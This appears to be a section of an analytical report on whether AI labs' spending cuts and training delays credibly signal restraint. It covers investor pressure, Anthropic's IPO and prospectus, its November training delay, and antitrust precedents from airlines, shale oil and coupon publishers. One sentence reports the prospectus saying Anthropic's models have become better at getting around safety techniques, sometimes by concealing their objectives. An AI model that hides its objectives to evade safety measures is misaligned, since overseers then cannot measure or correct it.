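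The four companies would need about $147 billion, roughly a fifth of their forecast capex for 2026, to bring free cash flow back to its level of a year earlier. If they all cut capex by 20%, a rival could therefore attribute the cuts entirely to shareholder pressure rather than a wish to slow frontier AI.

### Why growth investors might punish a slowdown

Anthropic's investors have different expectations. The day after its IPO, the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Only very fast growth could justify that price.

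Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth 10 times its sales in three years. For the current price to make sense, sales would have to grow by a factor of:

40 × 1.10³ / 10 ≈ 5.3

That is about 75% a year. If a slowdown reduced growth to 50% a year, the company would be worth only about 25 times its current sales:

10 × 1.50³ / 1.10³ ≈ 25

The share price would fall by more than a third, even though sales were still growing quickly. A mature company with the same sales but valued at 10 times sales would have much less to lose.

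### When a cut is cheap

Meta's cuts in 2022 and 2023 show how investors can reward a company for spending less. On October 27, 2022, its shares fell by almost a quarter after it announced weak results and its first capital spending forecast for 2023. On February 2, 2023, they rose by 23% after it cut that forecast and announced a $40 billion share buyback. Some of the rise came from the buyback and better-than-expected revenue, but a company sacrifices little by cutting spending if the cut raises its value.

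Investors' reactions can also change whether a bluff is profitable. In the earlier example of a costly signal, a lab that was slowing lost $2 billion by giving up a data center and gained $3 billion from being believed, while a bluffing lab lost $6 billion and gained $5 billion. The table adds a change in market value, assuming each lab's executives care as much about a dollar of market value as about a dollar of profit.

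| Investors' reaction | Net gain to a lab that is slowing | Net gain to a lab that is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Shares gain $2 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Shares lose $2 billion | −$1 billion | −$3 billion |

If investors don't react to the cut, only the honest lab gives up the site, so a rival can believe the signal. If investors reward the cut, both labs give up the site, and doing so no longer shows which lab is honest. If investors punish it, neither lab gives up the site unless its executives care about something other than money. Cuts that investors dislike are therefore better evidence of restraint, but rivals should expect to see fewer of them.

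Companies with no interest in signaling restraint also cut spending more often when investors want cuts, which further weakens the signal, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

A rival should therefore compare a cut with what investors had been asking for. In August 2026, SpaceX shareholders would probably have welcomed lower spending on xAI's data centers, so a cut there would have been weak evidence of restraint. A cut at Microsoft or Google would have been stronger evidence, because their cloud backlogs were reassuring investors. The share price's reaction is a useful check, but executives' expectations when they decided are what matter, because an executive who expected investors to approve did not knowingly make a sacrifice, even if the shares then fell.

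### Who can disregard shareholders

Executives can accept a lower share price more easily if shareholders can't remove them. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta because his shares carry ten votes each, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through similar shares. Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder.

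Voting control protects a founder who wants to race as well as one who wants to slow down. After Meta's shares fell 11% in October 2025, Zuckerberg planned an even larger increase in spending. But a founder with control may still yield to investors. In October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter Capital asked Meta in an open letter to cut its annual capex by at least $5 billion and its staff costs by 20%. Altimeter could not have outvoted Zuckerberg, but Meta announced layoffs within weeks and cut its spending forecast several times over the following months. A falling share price also hurts employees, who receive part of their pay in stock and may leave.

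Anthropic has more protection from its shareholders than the hyperscalers do. Its founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Delaware law protects directors when they balance profit against the company's public-benefit purpose, as long as they are disinterested and informed. They lose that protection if no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Anthropic tells investors that it is a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors.

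These arrangements protect the founders more clearly than they protect a decision to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which would gain control only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, notes that the Trust gained power over outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that spring, but it distinguishes overseeing existing models from deciding whether to build the next one.

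Anthropic's cash also gives it some independence from investors. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and Reuters reports that the IPO raised $93.5 billion. If all the IPO money went to the company, it has about $225 billion, enough for more than three years of computing at the $70.7 billion it owes for the 12 months from October 2026. But its commitments grow, and $225 billion is only half of what it expects to owe by the end of 2030. Anthropic could disregard its share price for a while, but it will probably need investors or much higher revenue before the decade ends.

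### What Anthropic told investors about safety

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. If AI caused a large enough disaster, the insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses.

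Anthropic also warns that its position on safety could cost it business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning about heightened scrutiny and disproportionate regulation. The company had already faced such a backlash in February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the company lost a $200 million Pentagon contract and told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. Because Anthropic chose to bear this cost, the refusal is a costly signal that it limits how customers use its models, but not that it is developing them more slowly.

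The prospectus contains much less about slowing down. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. He says Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better successors to that AI. An investor who believed that warning would see a voluntary slowdown as a threat to the business.

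The November 2 amendment came closer to hinting at caution. In it, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Reaching that threshold would trigger extra safety rules under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. But the statement could also excite investors, since it implies that Anthropic's research is speeding up.

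Other commentators doubted that Anthropic would keep its safety commitments as a publicly traded company. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the filing as leaving the company "wiggle room" and predicted that pressure for profits would test its public-benefit commitment. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed checking whether the people who can pause a release keep that authority after Anthropic misses a revenue target.

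A prospectus is weak evidence of whether a company intends to slow down. A company that does has reason to say little about it while selling shares, and one that doesn't can safely include broad safety warnings. The warnings also help defend it against lawsuits if one of the risks comes true.

### The share price after the training delay

Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on November 30, six trading days after its shares began trading. The share price had already fallen about 10% on the second day and dropped below the $83 offer price on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). It reached a low of $73.85 that week.

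Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, so Anthropic beat the index by more than 14 percentage points. The shares closed at $106.45 and had never traded above $100 before that day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

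The rise in Anthropic's shares does not show that investors liked the delay. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of breaking encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, treats those rumors as a major cause of the rise. Reuters added to them that Monday by reporting that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The shares had also gained 11% on the previous Friday, before anyone outside the company probably knew about the delay.

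The timing only slightly helps separate the effect of the delay from that of the rumors. Lotz published a report on the delay at about 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before the market opened, so the opening price could have reflected it. The shares then rose about 8% more during the day, which is harder to attribute to news that was already public. But even the 7% jump at the opening combines both effects. If the rumors alone would have raised the price by 10%, the delay could have lowered it by about 3% without anyone noticing.

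A simple calculation suggests that the effect should have been small anyway. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers could still use all of Anthropic's current models. Suppose the delay makes all of the company's future growth arrive six weeks late and changes nothing else. With a required return of 10% a year, its value falls by:

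1 − 1 / 1.10^(6/52) ≈ 1.1%

That would be roughly $18 billion at Friday's closing price, a large sum but a small move for a share that had just risen 11% in a day. The loss would be greater if customers switched to a competitor's newer model, and smaller if Anthropic made up some of the lost time.

Investors might even have had reasons to approve. A theft of the model's weights or a serious accident could hurt Anthropic more than losing six weeks of growth. In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors too, and OpenAI also supported pacing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A lab loses less by waiting if its investors expect its competitors to wait too.

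### Whether a listed company can pause

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues in detail that Anthropic would find it very hard to stop after going public. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, implied that the company would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The company removed that commitment in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral promises no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

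The essay argues that Anthropic's valuation had come to depend on uninterrupted growth. It cites a PitchBook calculation that the May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow at least fivefold. Long computing contracts make a pause expensive, and an IPO adds quarterly earnings calls, where analysts can treat a late model as a failure.

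Customers and investors might reward caution, but the essay contends that they do so only when they can see it. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, which helped its reputation. When the research group SaferAI lowered its rating of Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to 1.7, the company's valuation kept climbing. Restraint in training is especially hard to see, so a company has little commercial reason to exercise it.

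The November delay contradicts the strongest version of this argument. Eleven days after its IPO, Anthropic postponed its most important training run, though no incident had forced it to, and its shares did not collapse. The delay also contradicts the expectation that Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. Amodei announced the decision publicly, which may have won Anthropic some of the credit that, according to the essay, restraint in training would never get.

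But the essay claimed only that Anthropic had removed its obligation to pause, not that it had lost the ability to. The delay was voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

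The circumstances were also unusually favorable. Anthropic had just raised a record sum, its share price was recovering, and its founders could not be outvoted on most matters. It had not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company, so it had not faced Sharma's test, a missed revenue target. A lab that was only pretending to slow down could have accepted a loss of about 1% in exchange for goodwill, especially if the delay set back its research by only a few days, as the AI Futures Project estimates.

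Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the rest of the announcement. Nolan reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that build its models, to work such as alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Tadepalli's formula, in which progress depends on labor to the power of 0.55, implies that if these moves took 150 people from a research staff of 1,500, software progress would slow by about 6%, or roughly three weeks over a year. The true effect depends on who moved and how much of their work AI can do. Outsiders can't verify the transfers from the company's accounts, and some alignment work also makes models more useful to customers.

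A longer delay would be stronger evidence, especially if a competitor were winning Anthropic's customers and shareholders were demanding a new model, because a bluffing lab would then have much more to lose by waiting. The January start date is an early chance to see this, since Anthropic has said it could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

Executives at other labs may learn more from the delay about investors than about Anthropic. Those who wanted to slow down but feared a collapse in the share price can now point to one short delay that did not cause a collapse. A similar delay is therefore easier to propose to a board, although the encryption rumors make it unclear how investors would react on an ordinary day.

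## Coordinating cutbacks through earnings calls: airlines, oil and antitrust law

A chief executive who has delayed a training run may want competitors to do the same, and may be tempted to suggest it on an earnings call because competitors listen to each other's calls. US airlines are the best-documented example of rivals who may have held back together in this way. For years, their executives told investors that the industry should limit its seats. Economists later found that airlines offered fewer seats on routes where all the main competitors had been saying this. Passengers also sued the four largest airlines.

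### Why an airline doesn't want to cut seats alone

Airlines use the term "capacity discipline" for limiting the seats they offer. Suppose two airlines each fly 500 seats a day on the same route. Each seat sells for $200 and costs $100 to fly, and removing 20 seats from the route would raise the fare to $204.

| Seats removed | Airline A's daily profit | Airline B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
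| A removes 20 | $49,920 | $52,000 |
| Each removes 10 | $50,960 | $50,960 |

If A cuts alone, it loses a little money while B collects the higher fare, but both gain if both cut. Each is then tempted to restore its 10 seats, which would earn it $51,000 if the other kept its cut and the fare fell only to $202. Each airline therefore wants to know what the other will do, but antitrust law forbids them to agree on cuts.

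Executives could still talk to investors. According to ProMarket, United's chief executive, Glenn Tilton, said on an April 2010 call that the industry could fully recover only "through capacity discipline".

### What the airline study found

In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022) tested whether such talk preceded capacity cuts. They matched transcripts of earnings calls by 11 US airlines from late 2002 to 2016 with monthly government data on the seats each airline offered between each pair of airports. They focused on the legacy airlines, older national carriers such as American, Delta and United.

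Coding the calls took some judgment, because executives often described capacity discipline without using the phrase. The economists used text-analysis software to find likely passages, including those that mentioned capacity together with demand or economic growth, and then read them. In one example from the 2021 version of *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, an Alaska Airlines executive in early 2014 praised United, Virgin and Southwest by name for their discipline on the West Coast. In another, an executive at American complained that small cuts by American alone would "just put us at a further competitive disadvantage."

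The economists counted a route as having coordinated talk only if at least two legacy airlines flew it and all of them had recently discussed capacity discipline. Airlines offered about 2% fewer seats on those routes. An earlier discussion paper by Ciliberto, Aryal and Leyden estimated the reduction at 1.79%.

The economists found the reduction in seats only on routes where the legacy airlines had discussed capacity discipline in the same quarter. That fits coordination better than the innocent explanation that each airline told investors about its own plans and then carried them out. Suppose American competes with Delta on one route and with United on another, and that American and Delta discuss capacity discipline in a quarter when United doesn't. American should cut seats on both routes if it is only following its own plan, but only on the route it shares with Delta if it is coordinating.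 The economists made this comparison across the whole network, after controlling for anything that affected all of one airline's routes in the same quarter.

The estimated effect was similar before 2010 (2.06%) and afterward (1.93%), so neither the financial crisis nor the mergers that followed it is likely to explain the whole result. But the study is observational. If demand happened to weaken on particular routes just when all their airlines were discussing discipline, the estimate could reflect weak demand rather than coordination. The study also cannot show what executives intended.

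In slides for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, Aryal described a conflict in which antitrust law discourages companies from telling competitors their plans while financial regulation encourages them to tell investors. Aryal also quoted an OECD warning that shared information can give companies a point to coordinate on and let them monitor each other. An AI developer looking for assurance that its rivals have slowed wants both the point of coordination and the monitoring.

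### The passengers' lawsuits

Passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United in July 2015, alleging that the four had conspired since January 2009 to limit seats and raise fares. They sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Competitors may lawfully watch and copy each other if they have no agreement. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must allege facts that point to an agreement, not only parallel behavior.

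Southwest settled for $15 million in January 2018, denying wrongdoing but promising to help the plaintiffs against the remaining airlines, according to PYMNTS's *US* (2018). American settled for $45 million, ch-aviation reports.

Delta and United kept fighting the claims, but in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2023), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to end the case against them before trial. She found enough circumstantial evidence of a conspiracy for the claims to proceed, but did not decide whether one had existed. According to Insurance Journal (2023), United called its conduct "perfectly rational Economics 101", and Delta said it had always set its capacity independently. The same article reported that passengers would receive no settlement money until the claims against both airlines were resolved.

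Delta and United also argued that they had limited seats because of economic conditions and, later, to satisfy investors. The plaintiffs answered that limiting seats raises industry profits only if airlines coordinate, Courthouse News reports. Pressure from investors may therefore be an incomplete defense. Plaintiffs could make the same argument against AI companies that all cut spending after their shareholders demanded it, if each company's cuts made sense only because the others were cutting too.

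### Shale oil and Scott Sheffield

Shareholders pressed US shale oil companies even harder. During the 2010s, many of these companies borrowed heavily to drill more wells, and their investors lost money when oil prices fell. Shareholders then demanded that producers drill less and return more cash, so an executive's promise of restraint could both please investors and reassure competitors.

In its May 2024 complaint about Exxon Mobil's purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, the FTC alleged that Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, had tried to coordinate oil output with other producers. The complaint cited his private messages to officials of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and his public remarks, including a warning that shareholders would punish any company that went back to growth. This would be an unusual way to enforce restraint, because the punishment would come from investors rather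 than competitors. Sheffield denied colluding with OPEC, as did John Hess, the chief executive of Hess, whom the FTC accused in a similar case, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Tosses Orders Against Exxon, Chevron Board Appointments* (2025).

The FTC let the merger proceed, but in January 2025 it announced a final order barring Exxon from putting Sheffield on its board or taking his advice. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2025) dissented, joined by Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. She objected that the order targeted someone who was not a party to it. According to the FTC's later order, the dissenters also argued that Exxon and Pioneer's combined share of the world oil market was far too small to make coordination likely.

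On July 17, 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the restrictions aside. No court had ruled on whether Sheffield's statements were lawful, and the case was about a merger, so it is weak guidance on what an executive can lawfully say about restraint.

### When a public statement becomes an invitation

An invitation to collude is an offer to a competitor to stop competing. The FTC can challenge one even if the competitor never accepts, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. Customers can't sue under that law, so they have to prove an agreement under the Sherman Act.

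The clearest example from an earnings call involves newspaper coupons. Valassis and News America were the only two publishers of the coupon booklets that came with American newspapers. Between 2001 and 2004, competition between them drove prices down by nearly 20%, to less than $5 a page per thousand booklets, according to the FTC (2006). Valassis had been trying to win back a 50% market share, but on its July 22, 2004 call it announced a new approach.

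The FTC alleged that Valassis offered to stop pursuing News America's customers if News America stopped pursuing Valassis's. It said Valassis also proposed returning to the old price of $6 a page and threatened to resume the price war if its rival kept competing. According to Cahill, a law firm, the agency thought these details went far beyond what companies normally tell investors. Valassis settled and accepted an order against such offers. The FTC also said that "a public venue does not necessarily mitigate the threat to competition," according to Mondaq.

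A company can therefore announce its own plans much more safely than it can offer terms. The table applies this distinction to four invented statements by an AI lab.

| Statement | What a rival learns | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| "We will start our next training run in April instead of January." | The lab's own plan, which it can still change | Low |
| "The whole industry should slow down." | The lab's opinion, but nothing about its plans | Low alone, though a plaintiff could use it as evidence of an agreement |
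| "We will wait until April if our rivals do too." | The lab is willing to cooperate, and on what terms | Higher, because it resembles an offer |
| "We and our rivals have agreed to wait until April." | A joint plan | Highest |

Unfortunately, the conditional statement is also the most useful one for a lab that wants to slow down only if its rival does too. In the earlier example, a lab valued a joint slowdown at 3, a race at 1 and slowing alone at 0. If it slows unconditionally and its rival follows with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q*, which is better than racing only if *q* is above one-third. If it promises to slow only once it can verify that its rival has slowed, it gets 3 or 1 and never 0. But the condition that protects the lab from slowing alone also makes its statement look like one side of an agreement.

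### What AI companies have said

Anthropic made a conditional statement of this kind in June 2026, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI argued instead that week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

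Anthropic's statement was much vaguer than Valassis's offer. It contained no date, price or division of customers, and gave a safety reason unrelated to higher profits. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against an actual agreement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they usually skip this weighing and condemn agreements to limit output. An agreement to stop developing products could count as one.

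Safety might not be an accepted defense even if a court weighed the effects. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead suggests that judges could be more open to a safety defense for AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

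Felstead also discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer would pause if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and others building similar models would then pause too. The legal risk rises with how firmly the labs commit themselves, from low if each decides for itself to high if they sign an agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor fall in between. But anything that makes a joint pause reliable, such as a duty to notify other labs or a penalty for cheating, also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

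In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support and asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026).

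Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (SpaceXAI in the lawsuit) on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

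The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation. Supreme Court decisions since 1961 have protected such requests, even when companies jointly seek rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs may struggle to show that the companies agreed on anything definite and acted on it. Companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay model releases, and the hyperscalers' capital spending was still at record levels that autumn.

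The November training delay falls on the safer side of this line. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral. If Anthropic had offered to extend its delay in return for delays at OpenAI and Google, rivals would have learned more about its intentions, but plaintiffs could also have used the offer as evidence in an antitrust suit.

### Whether AI companies will get an exemption

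AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect themselves from smaller competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson had said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption.

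Some critics outside government agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

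Such a letter would give only partial protection, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at a certain capability level would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Such a law would also give each lab better reason to believe that the others would stop.

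Until then, fear of lawsuits may discourage even modest cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that this fear could deter labs from testing models together or sharing safety information.

### How AI labs differ from airlines

Airlines publish their schedules in advance, and the government publishes monthly figures for the seats they offer, so an airline can see within weeks whether a competitor has kept to its stated plan. A lab's capital spending is published quarterly, without a breakdown between research and serving customers. The economists needed 14 years of monthly data on many routes to detect a 2% reduction in seats, whereas the four hyperscalers together publish only 16 quarterly capital spending figures a year.

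Cutting back also rewards airlines and AI labs differently. When airlines remove seats together, fares rise and the airlines earn more almost immediately. A lab that slows research doesn't make its existing model more valuable, and customers may leave for a better one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. The two airlines in the example fit that description well. A lab that would rather slow down with the others than race ahead of them has an assurance problem instead, so it takes less to deter it from cheating.

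However, labs could profit from a joint slowdown, because they would all spend less on research and keep their chips competitive for longer without losing customers to each other. If several labs cut spending together, outsiders would therefore have to consider collusion for profit as well as restraint. Both could be true, since a company might worry about safety and also welcome the savings.

Airlines also face fewer outside competitors, because US law bars foreign airlines from domestic routes. American labs compete with Chinese developers, who may not join a slowdown. OpenAI does not hold public earnings calls. An airline that sees a competitor adding seats can add its own in the next schedule, but a lab that discovers a rival's secret training run may already be a model generation behind.
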